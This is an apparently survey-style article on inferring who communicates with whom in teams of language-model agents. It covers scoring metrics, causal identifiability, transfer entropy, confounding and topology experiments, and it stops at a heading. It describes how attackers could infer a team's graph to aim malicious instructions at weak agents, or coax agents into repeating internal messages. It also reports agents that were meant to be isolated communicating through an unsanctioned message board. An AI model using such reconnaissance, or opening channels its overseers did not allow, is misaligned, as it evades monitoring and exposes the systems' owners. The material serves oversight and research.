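# Inferring who communicates with whom in teams of language-model agents

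## Agent teams, their communication graphs and how guesses about them are scored

An agent is a large language model that has been given a role, instructions, a task and often tools. An agent team is several agents working in one system, which research papers usually call an LLM-based multi-agent system. Developers build teams to write software, serve customers and do research. Li, Domico and colleagues (2026) built a customer-service team of five agents for their experiments in *MESA*: one talks to the customer, one looks up records, one has the refund policy, one handles transactions and one supervises. Each can access only the records its role requires, so a correct refund decision depends on the relevant facts reaching the agent that needs them.

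A team's communication graph, which most papers call its communication topology, is the pattern of which agents pass information to which others. It affects how well the team works and how far a mistake or a malicious instruction spreads. Outsiders usually cannot see the graph, and sometimes the people who run the team cannot see all of it. Since 2025, several research groups have asked whether an observer can infer it from the text the agents produce.

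### How a run proceeds

Most of this research rests on one simple model. Wu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CIA*, which presents an attack for inferring the graph from outside, write the output of agent i as

r_i = LLM(p_i, q, O_i)

Here p_i is the agent's profile (its standing instructions, the tools it may call and other settings), q is the user's query, and O_i is the set of outputs agent i receives from its predecessors, the agents that send it their outputs. One agent, the decision agent, writes the team's final answer from the query and the outputs it receives. *Concealing LLM-Based Multi-Agent Topology via Phantom Structure Injection* (2026) uses the same equations to hide the graph rather than infer it.

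The equation determines the order in which agents work. In *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), an agent starts only once all its predecessors have produced their outputs. The graph cannot contain a loop, because agents in a loop would wait for each other and never start. Mathematicians call a graph of one-way arrows without loops a directed acyclic graph. The team may repeat this process for several rounds. At the end, some systems take a majority vote, some let a chosen agent decide, and some use the output of the last agent in the order.

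Take a team of four that solves maths problems. A planner (agent 1) breaks the problem into steps and sends the plan to two solvers (agents 2 and 3). Both solvers send their solutions to a checker (agent 4), which compares them and writes the answer. In the notation above:

r_1 = LLM(p_1, q, nothing)
r_2 = LLM(p_2, q, {r_1})
r_3 = LLM(p_3, q, {r_1})
r_4 = LLM(p_4, q, {r_2, r_3})

The plan shaped both solutions, so traces of it may well appear in the checker's answer even though the checker never reads the plan. The solvers don't read each other's work, but their outputs will probably look alike because both followed the same plan for the same problem. Similarity that comes from a shared task, model or source rather than from a message is called confounding, and it is the main obstacle to inferring a graph from text.

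Two agents can reach the same answer without communicating. *Discovering Efficient and Explainable Communication Topologies for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) includes a logged run in which a "math solver" and a "mathematical analyst" worked on a word problem about the time needed to paint some rooms. Each agent received only the query. The solver multiplied seven remaining rooms by seven and got 49, while the analyst subtracted 35 from 84 and also got 49. Someone who compared only their answers might wrongly infer that the two had communicated.

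### The graph and its usual shapes

In a communication graph the agents are nodes, and an arrow, or edge, runs from one agent to another where the second receives the first one's output. The planner's team has four edges: 1→2, 1→3, 2→4 and 3→4. An adjacency matrix, usually written A, holds the same information as a grid of ones and zeros. Cheung, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion*, set the entry A_ij to 1 when agent j can receive messages from agent i, so rows are senders and columns are receivers:

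| Sender | to 1 | to 2 | to 3 | to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (planner) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 (solver) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 (solver) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 (checker) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Papers differ in how they define the direction of an edge. Shen and colleagues put the receiver first in one passage and the sender first in another, so the convention is worth checking before comparing results.

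A few shapes recur in these graphs. In a chain, each agent passes its output to the next. A star has one central agent linked to all the others, and a tree branches out from a root. In a complete graph, every pair of agents has a link. The planner's team is none of these, because its two branches meet again at the checker. For four agents, a chain has 3 edges. A complete graph has 6 if information flows only from earlier agents to later ones, and 12 if every pair talks in both directions. Li and colleagues count each direction as a separate edge, and their five-agent teams have 4 edges in a chain, 8 in a hub-and-spoke and 20 in a complete graph (which they call a mesh).

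A two-way mesh contains loops, which the model above does not allow. Agents in a debate form such a mesh, because each reads the others' last answers and then revises its own. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Know the Shape, Find the Fault*, avoid the loops by making each turn a separate node. An agent that speaks three times appears as three nodes, and every arrow points forward in time.

The model also assumes that agents exchange text. *Beyond tokens*, a 2026 survey, covers systems in which the sender passes on its internal numerical states directly, so an observer has no message to read on that edge.

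### The intended graph and the actual graph

The intended graph consists of the edges that the designers set up or allowed. The actual graph consists of the edges along which information passed in a given run. It may lack some intended edges and include others that the designers did not allow.

The actual communication graph may be smaller than the declared topology because a run may leave some channels idle. As Li and colleagues point out, the declared topology specifies only which messages are possible. When they analyse a team, they keep an edge only if some agent consumes its message before the team produces its result.

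The actual graph may also be larger than the designed one. Suppose the two solvers in the example can open the same working folder. Solver 2 saves half-finished notes there, and solver 3 reads them. Information has moved from solver 2 to solver 3 without a message, so the actual graph has a fifth edge that is not in the design. This could do real harm because the checker treats agreement between the solvers as a sign that the answer is right, and solver 3 may have copied solver 2's mistake.

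Working teams do coordinate through files. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes sixteen agents that wrote a 100,000-line program with no messaging between them and no agent in charge. Each agent claimed a task by writing a small text file into a shared code repository, then merged the others' changes with its own. A graph drawn from messages alone would have sixteen nodes and no edges. Destefanis and Aste's *When Agents Coordinate* (2026) handles this by making files nodes too. A write becomes a directed edge from agent to file, and a read becomes one from file to agent, so the graph can connect one write to many readers, some of them much later. The method still records no edge when an agent opens a file through the command line instead of the dedicated file tool.

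Sometimes the user does not choose the intended graph. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, the manual for a coding product, distinguishes subagents, which mostly report back to the agent that called them and so form something close to a star, from teammates, which message one another directly. When the team feature is on, any subagent the model gives a name starts as a teammate, so a team can form without the user asking for one. The actual graph differed much more from the intended one in July 2026, when roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that the company had meant to isolate from one another communicated through an unsanctioned message board, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

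### Who can see what, and why they want the graph

A rival company or an outside attacker normally has only black-box access, meaning it can send queries and read final answers. *IP Leakage Attacks Targeting LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that commercial developers typically expose only the first agent's input and the last agent's output. A rival wants the communication graph to save money, because a good team takes time and computation to design, a badly arranged one can do worse than a single agent, and a leaked design costs little to copy. An attacker can use the graph to choose a target. Wu and colleagues warn that someone who knows it can pick out the critical or weak agents and aim malicious instructions at them. In the example, the target would probably be the planner, since both solutions depend on its output.

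Some attackers obtain the messages between agents without sender or receiver labels. They might persuade an agent to repeat what it has read, or find the text in leaked memory. Cheung and colleagues assume an attacker who has the intermediate messages in the order the agents wrote them. They still call this setting black-box, though it reveals far more than a final answer does. Because no agent can have read a message that did not yet exist, the order alone rules out six of the twelve possible arrows in the four-agent team.

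A participant in a joint project sees whatever its own agent receives. *WebWeaver* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a research collaboration in which each university runs one agent. The attacker controls a single agent, knows which others take part and may ask its neighbours to resend earlier context. If that agent were the checker, the attacker would have both solutions but would have to guess from their style and content which agent wrote each. The attacker would have no direct evidence about the edges that leave the planner.

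The system's owner, anyone the owner appoints to oversee it and, after something has gone wrong, investigators have access to full logs. A good log includes each agent's transcript, with its messages, tool calls and, where the system keeps it, written reasoning. The graph can then be trivial to read off. For example, the log of the room-painting run lists what each agent received. The analyst's output went to a programmer and an inspector, the programmer's went to the inspector, and a final agent read all four.

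Finding the structure often takes more work, because software frameworks keep logs in different formats and many do not record it. Liu and colleagues built a tool that uses a language model and fixed rules to recover the structure from the messages. It extracts individual relations between agents, then uses them to assign the team a general type: layered, centralised, decentralised or built around a shared message pool. The reported accuracy covers only the type, which the tool got right for 93.8% of 851 naturally occurring runs. But each framework in that set came with only one type of team, so the style of a log could reveal the type. On 408 runs from a single framework, which removed that clue, the tool's accuracy was 76.5%, compared with 25% for guessing.

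Owners want to know who communicates with whom so that they can find faults. When Liu and colleagues told a small model which type of team it was looking at and how such teams tend to fail, its score for diagnosing failures roughly doubled. For an overseer, checking every message costs money, slows the team down and produces false alarms. In the customer-service team of Li and colleagues, the most vulnerable fifth of the channels accounted for 59% of successful attacks, so an overseer who knows which channels those are can watch far fewer channels. An investigator wants to establish who told whom, and even privileged access may not settle it. METR worked from more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, and a small fraction of the communication was still missing.

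### Scoring a guess

Researchers test an inference method on teams whose graph they already know. The four-agent team has six forward pairs, meaning pairs in which the first agent has the lower number and works before or alongside the second. Four of these pairs are edges, and the other two, 1→4 and 2→3, are not.

Suppose a method reports all six pairs as edges. Precision is the share of reported edges that are real, here 4 out of 6, or 0.67. Recall is the share of real edges that the method reports, here 4 out of 4, or 1. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 0.8 here. That seems fairly high for a method that has learned only the order of the agents. But its false positive rate, the share of unconnected pairs that it wrongly reports as connected, is 2 out of 2, the worst possible value.

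Many methods give each pair a score instead of a plain yes or no. Imagine one that produces these:

| Pair | Real edge? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1→2 | yes | 0.9 |
| 1→3 | yes | 0.8 |
| 2→4 | yes | 0.7 |
| 1→4 | no | 0.5 |
| 3→4 | yes | 0.4 |
| 2→3 | no | 0.3 |

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random real edge scores higher than a random absent one, with ties counting as half. Four real and two absent edges make eight comparisons. The real edge scores higher in seven of them, and in the other, the real edge 3→4 scores below the absent edge 1→4, so the AUC is 0.875. Random guessing gives 0.5, as does the method that reports every edge, because all its scores tie.

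Unlike AUC, the other measures depend on the cut-off between "edge" and "no edge". With a cut-off of 0.6, the method reports three edges, all real, for an F1 of 0.86 and no false positives. At 0.45 it adds the false edge 1→4, which lowers F1 to 0.75 and raises the false positive rate to 0.5. At 0.35 it also finds the last real edge, and F1 rises to 0.89. Someone facing an unknown team cannot tell which cut-off is best without knowing the real edges, so a high AUC does not guarantee a good graph in practice.

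The choice of pairs matters just as much. If the test counts all twelve ordered pairs, including backward ones such as 4→1, there are eight absent edges instead of two. A method that reports every forward pair and rejects every backward one then has a false positive rate of 0.25 and an AUC of 0.875, though it uses no more information than before. Plain accuracy, the share of pairs classified correctly, is even easier to inflate. Wu and colleagues asked GPT-5 to infer graphs for teams of seven agents with about nine edges each. Its accuracy was 0.80, but its F1 was 0.31 and its AUC was 0.58, not much better than chance. If all 42 ordered pairs of seven agents are counted, a method that reported no edges would have an accuracy of about 0.79.

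Xiong and colleagues rank each agent's candidate neighbours and score the ranking by mean reciprocal rank, which is high when the true neighbours are near the top. They ignore the direction of edges, so even a perfect score would not show who informed whom. Cheung and colleagues add a graph similarity score, which is one minus the ratio of the number of changes needed to turn one graph into the other to the number needed to erase both. If erasing a graph means deleting its agents as well as its edges, the six-edge guess scores 1 − 2/18, or 0.89. This is higher than its F1 because the score also counts the four agents, which are the same in both graphs.

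The false positive rate probably matters most to an overseer, because its effect grows with the size of the team. A chain of 16 agents has 15 real edges among 120 forward pairs. A method that finds all 15 but wrongly flags a tenth of the other 105 pairs will also report ten or eleven edges that do not exist, about two in five of all the edges it reports.

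## What theory says can be recovered from outputs

Agents usually pick their words partly at random, so a team that answers the same query twice will produce somewhat different text. This variation is what makes inference possible. If solver 2's output changes from run to run in step with the planner's, something probably links them. The model of a run needs one more term to make this precise:

r_i = f_i(q, O_i, e_i)

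Here f_i is agent i's fixed behaviour, including its model and instructions, and e_i is its sampling noise, the randomness in how it picks its words. The argument assumes that each agent's noise is independent of every other agent's.

### Repeated runs of one query

Suppose an observer runs the planner's team many times with the same query and instructions. Substituting each equation into the next shows which noise terms reach which output:

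- r_1 (planner) depends on e_1
- r_2 (solver) depends on e_1 and e_2
- r_3 (solver) depends on e_1 and e_3
- r_4 (checker) depends on e_1, e_2, e_3 and e_4

Two outputs can vary together only if they share a noise term. They share one if a path of edges leads from one agent to the other, as from the planner to the checker, or if both agents have a common ancestor, as the two solvers do. Otherwise the outputs are statistically independent, however similar they look. The two agents that both got 49 in the room-painting run would probably get 49 almost every time, and such constant agreement is not evidence that either sent the other a message.

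Repeated runs also provide a baseline. Solver 2's output from Monday's run cannot have influenced solver 3's output from Tuesday's, so whatever the two have in common comes from the query, the model and the instructions. Only the extra similarity within a run points to a link. *SPREAD, a framework and open-source R toolbox to quantify behavioural contagion* describes a similar check, which combines individuals from different groups into artificial ones and tests whether the method wrongly finds contagion there. The baseline works only if the query stays the same. If the query changes between runs, all the outputs change with it, and agents that never communicate will look connected. (CIA, the attack by Wu and colleagues, has its own correction for shared content.)

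Without sampling variation, passive observation of a fixed query reveals nothing about the communication graph, because every run produces the same four texts and any graph fits them, including one with no edges. In practice, some variation usually remains. Shah (2026) explains in *Causal Agent Replay* that hosted models vary even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness, because of rounding and because the provider processes requests in batches of different sizes. A local model that handles one request at a time with a fixed random seed produces the same output every time.

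A single run is sometimes enough to infer a link. Suppose the planner invents a variable name and solver 2 uses the same one. If solver 2 would use that name only once in a million runs without the plan, the match gives about 20 bits of evidence that the plan reached it. That probability may be higher if both agents are built on the same model, because they may favour the same "random" names. Investigators who trace distinctive messages through logs rely on the same reasoning.

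### The planner's team in bits

Mutual information measures how much one output reveals about another. One bit is the amount needed to settle a fair coin toss. Suppose the planner picks method A or method B with equal probability, and each solver independently follows the plan 90% of the time. If two agents each use both methods equally often and agree in a share a of runs, their mutual information is

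I = 1 + a log2(a) + (1 − a) log2(1 − a)

The planner and a solver agree with probability a = 0.9, so their outputs share I ≈ 0.53 bits of mutual information. The two solvers agree when both follow the plan (probability 0.81) or both depart from it (0.01), so for them a = 0.82 and I ≈ 0.32 bits, even though they never communicate.

Now add a fifth agent, an estimator, which also reads the plan but follows it only 75% of the time.

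| Pair | Real edge? | Agreement | Shared information |
|---|---|---|---|
| planner and solver 2 | yes | 90% | 0.53 bits |
| solver 2 and solver 3 | no | 82% | 0.32 bits |
| planner and estimator | yes | 75% | 0.19 bits |
| solver 2 and estimator | no | 70% | 0.12 bits |

No similarity threshold separates the real edges from the false one, because any threshold low enough to include the edge from the planner to the estimator also includes the false edge between the solvers. More runs don't help, because the false edge reflects a real statistical dependence. With a 5% significance test and an 80% chance of detection, an observer would need about 20 runs to detect the false edge and about 30 to detect the weaker real one.

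The remedy is to condition on the planner, which means comparing the solvers separately for each plan. In 1,000 runs the planner should pick method A about 500 times:

| Runs in which the planner picked A | Solver 3 uses A | Solver 3 uses B |
|---|---|---|
| Solver 2 uses A | 405 | 45 |
| Solver 2 uses B | 45 | 5 |

When the planner picks A, solver 3 uses A in 405 of the 450 runs where solver 2 does, and in 45 of the 50 where solver 2 does not. Both shares are 90%, so once the planner's choice is known, solver 2's choice doesn't help predict solver 3's. The same is true when the planner picks B. Conditioning on the planner's choice therefore reduces the mutual information between the two solvers' choices from 0.32 bits to zero, which removes the false edge between them.

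Conditioning can also expose a real but hidden edge. Suppose solver 3 copies solver 2's method from their shared folder in a fifth of runs and otherwise behaves as before. The solvers then share about 0.02 bits of information after conditioning on the plan, whereas they would share none without the hidden edge. Detecting this very weak signal would take roughly 300 runs.

Conditioning also depends on reading the plan accurately. If the software that labels the plans mistakes A for B one time in ten, the solvers still share about 0.09 bits given the label, four times the signal from the hidden folder, even when neither has seen the other's work. With real text, no label captures everything in a plan that might shape a solution, so some false similarity probably remains after any correction.

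### When the outputs determine the graph

Mutual information is symmetric, so the planner and solver 2 share 0.53 bits whichever of them wrote first. Conditioning recovers some directions but not all. The pattern of dependence in the original four-agent team fits three graphs: the true one; one in which solver 2 informs the planner, which informs solver 3; and one in which solver 3 informs the planner, which informs solver 2. In all three, the solvers are independent given the planner, and both feed the checker. In general, even unlimited data identify only a Markov equivalence class, the set of graphs that imply the same independences, under the usual assumptions for inferring causal graphs from observation, which are listed in *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026).

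Knowing the order in which the outputs appeared removes this ambiguity. If the planner wrote first, only the true graph is left. The task also becomes simpler, because the observer only has to find, for each agent, which earlier outputs help predict its output once all the other earlier outputs are known. *Learning Directed Acyclic Graphs from Partial Orderings* (2024) describes this as a variable selection problem that can be solved efficiently even with many more variables than samples, but notes that complete orderings are rare in practice. Agent logs often have timestamps, so the order is known more often here than in most fields. When two solvers work at the same time, though, the order of their final outputs does not show whether one read the other's draft.

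Even with the order, the graph is identifiable only under several conditions.

The assumption of *no hidden common causes* requires that every influence that varies from run to run and affects two agents be among the observed outputs. *The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios* (2025) calls violations of this assumption inevitable in practice. A search engine that returns different pages on different days would make two agents vary together, as would a shared random seed or a model update halfway through the runs. The common cause may also be a channel missing from the communication graph. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) recounts an experiment by Riedl with groups of ten agents that could not see each other's guesses and did not know the size of their group. They learned only whether the collective result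 was too high or too low. Agents told to think about what the others might do still came to complement one another. The shared feedback linked all ten agents, although a graph of their direct messages would have no edges.

*Faithfulness* requires that real edges leave a statistical trace. An edge can leave none when effects along two paths cancel, or when a pattern shows only in combinations of outputs. Suppose the checker reports only whether the solvers used the same method. They agree in 82% of runs whichever method solver 2 picks, so the report and solver 2's choice share zero bits. The same is true of solver 3, so comparing pairs would miss both edges, although both are real. Once solver 3's method is known, solver 2's method determines the report, and the two share 0.68 bits. An observer who knows the order and conditions on all earlier outputs would therefore find the edges. An observer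 who relies on faithfulness when it fails gets a wrong graph, as *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards* (2026) points out, and more data would not correct it.

Recovering the communication graph requires some independent variation in every agent's output. If solver 2 repeated the planner's plan exactly in every run, no statistic could show whether the checker had read solver 2 or the planner. *A polynomial-time algorithm for learning nonparametric causal graphs* (2020) states this condition formally as the intersection property, under which a given order leads to a unique smallest graph. Agents that only relay text are likely to violate it.

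Recovering the communication graph takes enough runs of a team whose graph stays the same. Conditioning on other agents' outputs also weakens the signal from real edges. Given both solvers' outputs, the signal for the edge from the planner to the estimator drops from 0.19 bits to 0.04, so finding it takes well over a hundred runs. If the team also chooses who talks to whom anew in each run, the result is a mixture of different graphs.

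A message that an agent reads but ignores also cannot be inferred from outputs, however many runs are observed. The log contains the edge, but the output is the same as it would have been without the message.

### Changing an output

An overseer who controls the agents can change their outputs directly instead of waiting for them to vary by chance. Suppose the overseer replaces solver 2's output with method B in every run. The planner and solver 3 still pick each method half the time, so neither depends on solver 2. If the checker's answers shift, a path leads from solver 2 to the checker. Such an intervention shows the direction of influence, rules out a common cause, and works even on agents with no randomness.

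Changing one agent's output can show that it influences another agent, but the influence may pass through other agents. Changing the plan changes the checker's answer through the solvers, although the checker never reads the plan. To test for a direct edge, the overseer would hold both solvers' outputs fixed and change only the plan. If the checker's answers then stay the same, the checker either does not read the plan or does not use it.

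*Discovering Efficient and Explainable Communication Topologies for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* uses a variant for teams whose graph is known. It blocks the message on one edge, keeps the agents, prompts, settings and other channels the same, reruns the team and measures the change in its score. This shows whether the edge matters for the task, but it can miss an edge that duplicates another. For example, if two solvers send a checker the same correct answer, blocking either message alone may not change the score.

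Random sampling complicates the comparison. When the overseer changes solver 2's output and reruns the team, solver 3 produces new text simply because it samples again. Shah describes the same problem for the steps of a single agent, where resampling an early, irrelevant step appears to have an effect because it also resamples every later step. The overseer therefore has to compare many runs with the change against many runs without it.

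Changing one thing at a time can also give misleading results. Shah simulated a run that failed only if two steps both went wrong. Separate tests of each step overstated their combined effect. The Shapley value, which averages a step's contribution over all combinations of the other steps, was 0.44 for one step and 0.45 for the other, close to the equal split Shah had built in. The simulation had only three steps, and the computation needed for an exact calculation grows exponentially with the number of steps.

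*On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2012) proves that log2(N) + 1 experiments are enough to find all causal relations among N variables if each experiment may randomise any number of them at once and there are no hidden variables, feedback loops or selection effects. For 16 agents that means 5 experiments, compared with 15 when each randomises a single agent. Each experiment still consists of many runs. A user with black-box access cannot run these experiments directly, because they can change only the query, which reaches every agent at once.

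### Prediction over time

Economists and physicists have long faced a similar problem, usually with one long recording instead of many repeated runs. Granger (1969), in *Investigating Causal Relations by Econometric Models and Cross-spectral Methods*, proposed a testable definition of causality for such data, now called Granger causality. Under this definition, one series causes another if its past improves predictions of the other beyond what the rest of the available past allows. Granger warned that two series can appear to affect each other instantly because measurements are too infrequent or relevant variables are missing. A log that gives all the messages in a round the same timestamp has the first of these faults.

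Transfer entropy, which Schreiber, in *Measuring Information Transfer*, introduced, expresses a similar idea in bits and without assuming a linear relationship. In its simplest form, the transfer from J to I is

T(J→I) = sum of p(i', i, j) × log2[ p(i' | i, j) / p(i' | i) ]

where i and j are the present states of the two processes and i' is the next state of I. The value is zero if J's state adds nothing to a prediction of I that already uses I's own state. For variables with a joint normal distribution, *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables* (2009) proves that the two measures differ only by a factor of 2.

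Schreiber tested transfer entropy on a simulated row of linked elements in which influence could travel only one way. At one setting, the elements alternated in a fixed rhythm. Neighbours shared 1 bit of mutual information although nothing passed between them, and the transfer entropy was correctly zero. Transfer entropy does not by itself remove the effect of common causes. In recordings from a sleeping patient, Schreiber found more transfer from heart rate to breathing than the reverse, but noted that both might be responding to an outside trigger. An observer who knows the common driver can condition on it. *Causal Network Inference by Optimal Causation Entropy* (2014) shows that on directed trees, which branch like the planner's network, transfer entropy without suitable conditioning infers many links that do not exist.

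Conditioning also causes a problem when sources exert influence jointly. *Information Flows?* (2015) argues that transfer entropy can attribute this joint influence to a single source. This happens with the checker that only reports whether the solvers agree, because the 0.68 bits appear only when both solvers' choices are known. The problem does little harm when finding edges, since both solvers' edges are real, but it makes the number a poor measure of how much either solver contributed.

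Applying these methods to text requires a way to calculate how predictable a message is. Goodall, Luppi and Mediano (2026), in *Information Dynamics of Language Communication*, used a language model for this. Their semantic transfer entropy measures how much better the model predicts one speaker's words when it can see what the other speaker said earlier. In 300 conversations in which one person tried to persuade another to donate to charity, it averaged 1.70 bits per token (a word or part of a word) from persuader to listener and 0.05 in the other direction.

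That is a large difference, but everyone in those conversations was talking to everyone else. The tests show that the measure picks up the strength and direction of influence between people known to be connected, but not whether it can tell connected pairs from unconnected ones. A low score is also hard to interpret. Scores fell when persuaders told personal stories, perhaps because a story can affect listeners without making their next words much easier to predict. Goodall and colleagues say that a causal reading requires a conversation whose statistics do not change over time, an adequate language model and no hidden common causes such as a shared topic.

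*CASPIAN* (2026) applies conditional transfer entropy to logs from agent teams, with separate estimates for messages, memory, tools and running behaviour. It also uses "causal influence" to mean directed predictive dependence. Many teams produce too little data per run for such methods, because each agent speaks only once or a few times. The data must then come from repeated runs instead of one long history.

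### Cascades and wording

Another approach ignores most of the text and follows particular items through the network. *Inferring Networks of Diffusion and Influence* (Gomez-Rodriguez, Leskovec and Krause, 2010) introduced NetInf, a method for data that show when each website first mentioned a phrase but not where the site found it. In the model, a site that has the phrase passes it to each neighbour with a fixed probability after a random delay, usually short. Each site gets the phrase from only one other, so every phrase spreads as a tree.

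NetInf looks for the set of k edges that best explains the timings of all the phrases together. Finding the exact best set is computationally intractable, so the algorithm adds one edge at a time, choosing whichever improves the explanation most. This is guaranteed to reach at least 63% of the best possible score, and in simulations it reached about 97%. Because each edge is scored only by how much it adds to the explanation from the edges already chosen, NetInf leaves out many indirect links that a simple count of close timings would include.

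On simulated networks of 1,024 nodes, NetInf could recover more than 90% of the edges. It needed about two transmissions per edge, or about four when phrases spread widely, because each site then had more possible sources. It could not detect edges that no phrase had travelled along. NetInf did much worse on real data, when Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues tried to recover about 4,000 hyperlinks between 500 news sites and blogs. At the point where precision equals recall, both were 0.44 using the times of links and 0.28 using the times of phrases. Simple scoring gave 0.34 and 0.17. Hyperlinks are an imperfect record of who reads whom, so some of the inferences counted as errors may be correct. But the model also fits real delays badly, and sites pick up news from outside the network.

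Agent teams would fit the same assumptions poorly. How soon an agent repeats a phrase depends partly on how long its task takes. If solvers 2 and 3 both take a phrase from the plan and solver 2 finishes a minute earlier, solver 2 looks like solver 3's source because NetInf treats short delays as more likely. Agents that share a model may also produce the same phrase independently.

*The Bayesian Echo Chamber* (Guo, Blundell and colleagues, 2014) inferred who influences whom from speakers' word choices. It relied on a sociolinguistic finding that people drift towards the vocabulary of those with more power over them. In its model, a speaker's words come partly from a personal vocabulary and partly from the words others have used recently. Each pair of speakers has a weight for how strongly one draws on the other, and these weights form the influence network.

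In the transcript of a US Supreme Court case, a model based on wording assigned the most influence to the lawyer who spoke first. A model based only on who speaks after whom inferred that the justices influenced the lawyers. For the jury film *12 Angry Men*, the wording model ranked the juror who starts as the lone "not guilty" vote among the most influential, while the turn-taking model gave him little influence. Guo and colleagues judged the results by whether they fit what people know of the court and the plot, because the true influence network is unknown for both transcripts. The first lawyer may score highly because he was the first to use words that the case required of everyone. Since everyone in a courtroom or jury room hears everything, the network describes who influences whom among people who are all connected.

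### Similarity or influence

The Supreme Court lawyer illustrates a general problem. Friends may behave alike because one influences the other, or because they became friends through a trait they already shared, which sociologists call homophily. Shalizi and Thomas (2010) examined studies that claimed to show habits spreading between friends. They proved in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* that when the shared trait is unobserved, observational data cannot separate influence from homophily without strong extra assumptions.

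In the proof, Joey's behaviour yesterday is evidence about his hidden traits. Because Joey and Ian are friends, Joey's traits are evidence about Ian's, which help to predict what Ian does today. So Joey's past behaviour predicts Ian's behaviour even if neither influences the other. Adjusting for Ian's own past does not remove this association, and neither does adding a third friend to the data.

A hidden shared trait can produce the same directional pattern as influence. If Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey does not name Ian, influence should run mainly from Joey to Ian, whereas a shared trait might be expected to work equally in both directions. Some researchers had hoped to use this difference to distinguish influence from a shared trait. Shalizi and Thomas simulated 5,000 networks of 400 people with a hidden trait and no influence, and in about 77% of them the estimates still differed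 in the direction that influence would predict. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) adds shared environment as a second source of confounding, since people with social ties also tend to be exposed to the same things.

A form of homophily also occurs in agent teams. A developer may well link two coding agents that have the same model, instructions and documents, and these agents would write similar code even without the link. Unlike sociologists, the observer can use repeated runs. The model and instructions stay the same from run to run, so they cannot make two outputs vary together. Common causes in the shared environment that change between runs still can. An observer who sees each agent only once, or who compares many different agents in a large open network, faces the same problem as sociologists in full.

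Several replies to Shalizi and Thomas recover influence by adding assumptions. *Estimating Causal Peer Influence in Homophilous Social Networks by Inferring Latent Locations* (Shalizi and McFowland, 2016) showed that if ties form according to certain standard models, the pattern of ties reveals the hidden traits well enough to adjust for them, at least when the effects are additive. *A Bayesian Approach to Estimate Causal Peer Influence* (Um, 2024) extended this to allow for uncertainty about the inferred traits. Both methods need the network as an input, so they could help an overseer judge whether a known edge carries influence, but they are little use for finding the edges.

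*Negative controls* are more promising for that purpose. *Contagion Effect Estimation Using Proximal Embeddings* (2023) defines two kinds: an exposure that cannot affect the outcome under study, and an outcome that the exposure under study cannot affect. If the exposure and outcome in either case are correlated, a hidden cause probably explains it. *Identification and Estimation of Causal Peer Effects Using Double Negative Controls* (2021) proves that peer effects can be identified despite confounding by using a suitable control of each kind, provided both are associated with the hidden cause.

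Suitable controls are hard to find in friendship studies, but the owner of an agent team can build something close to one. The owner runs an extra copy of solver 2 with the same query, plan and search tools, but with no access to the shared folder and no way to send anything to solver 3. Any similarity between solver 3 and the copy must then come from what they have in common. If, over enough runs, solver 3 resembles the real solver 2 more than it resembles the copy, the difference is evidence of a hidden edge between solvers 2 and 3, though it does not show which way the information went.

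## Experiments on structure and task performance

Many papers on agent teams claim that the communication graph largely determines how well a team works. To test this, researchers keep the agents, prompts and questions the same and change only the edges.

### Sparse and dense graphs

Shen and colleagues wanted to know why sparse communication graphs sometimes help teams of agents. *Improving Multi-Agent Debate with Sparse Communication Topology* had already applied such graphs to debating agents in 2024. Shen and colleagues built teams of six GPT-3.5 agents, each with its own role, and gave them questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers many academic subjects. They started with a complete graph and removed edges at random until only a chain was left.

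For each graph they picked 500 questions that the team answered correctly and 500 that it got wrong. On the first set they made one agent give a wrong answer, and on the second they put the correct answer in one agent's prompt. They then checked whether the team's final answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Their measure for a graph of N agents is

effect = (1/N) × sum over agents of flip_i / √d_i

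where flip_i is 1 if changing agent i's output flips the result, and d_i is the agent's number of links.

When one agent disagreed with the others, its answer spread most in the complete graph, so a dense graph helps or hurts depending on whether that agent is right. The effect of wrong answers was up to 19% lower in the chain than in the complete graph, and the effect of correct answers was 10.5% higher in the complete graph than in the chain. When nobody interfered with the agents, accuracy was highest for graphs of moderate density.

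The division by √d_i makes the percentages hard to interpret. With six agents, each agent in a complete graph has five links, so a flip counts for 0.45, while in a chain a flip counts for about 0.80 on average. If all agents had equal influence, it would take 1.8 times as many flips in the complete graph to match the chain's score. The difference in how often one agent's error changes the team's answer is therefore probably much larger than 19%.

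A simple model from Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, shows why the benefit of communication depends on how good the agents already are. Suppose that in each round a wrong agent becomes right with probability a, and a right agent becomes wrong with probability b. If a share p of the agents are right, that share changes by

(1 − p)a − pb

which is negative whenever p is above a/(a + b). With a = 0.3 and b = 0.1 the threshold is 75%. Agents that start at 60% accuracy gain 6 points in the next round, and agents that start at 90% lose 6. The model assumes that a and b stay the same however many of an agent's peers are right, which is unlikely to hold exactly.

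Shen and colleagues suggest giving accurate agents many links and error-prone agents few, but it is difficult to know in advance which agents will be accurate. Their design method estimates this from the query and the agents' roles, and it reached an average accuracy of 91.4% on six benchmarks with GPT-4o agents. They also found that graphs from two earlier pruning methods, AgentPrune and AgentDropout, balanced the two effects no better than random graphs of moderate density.

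### Graphs designed for each query

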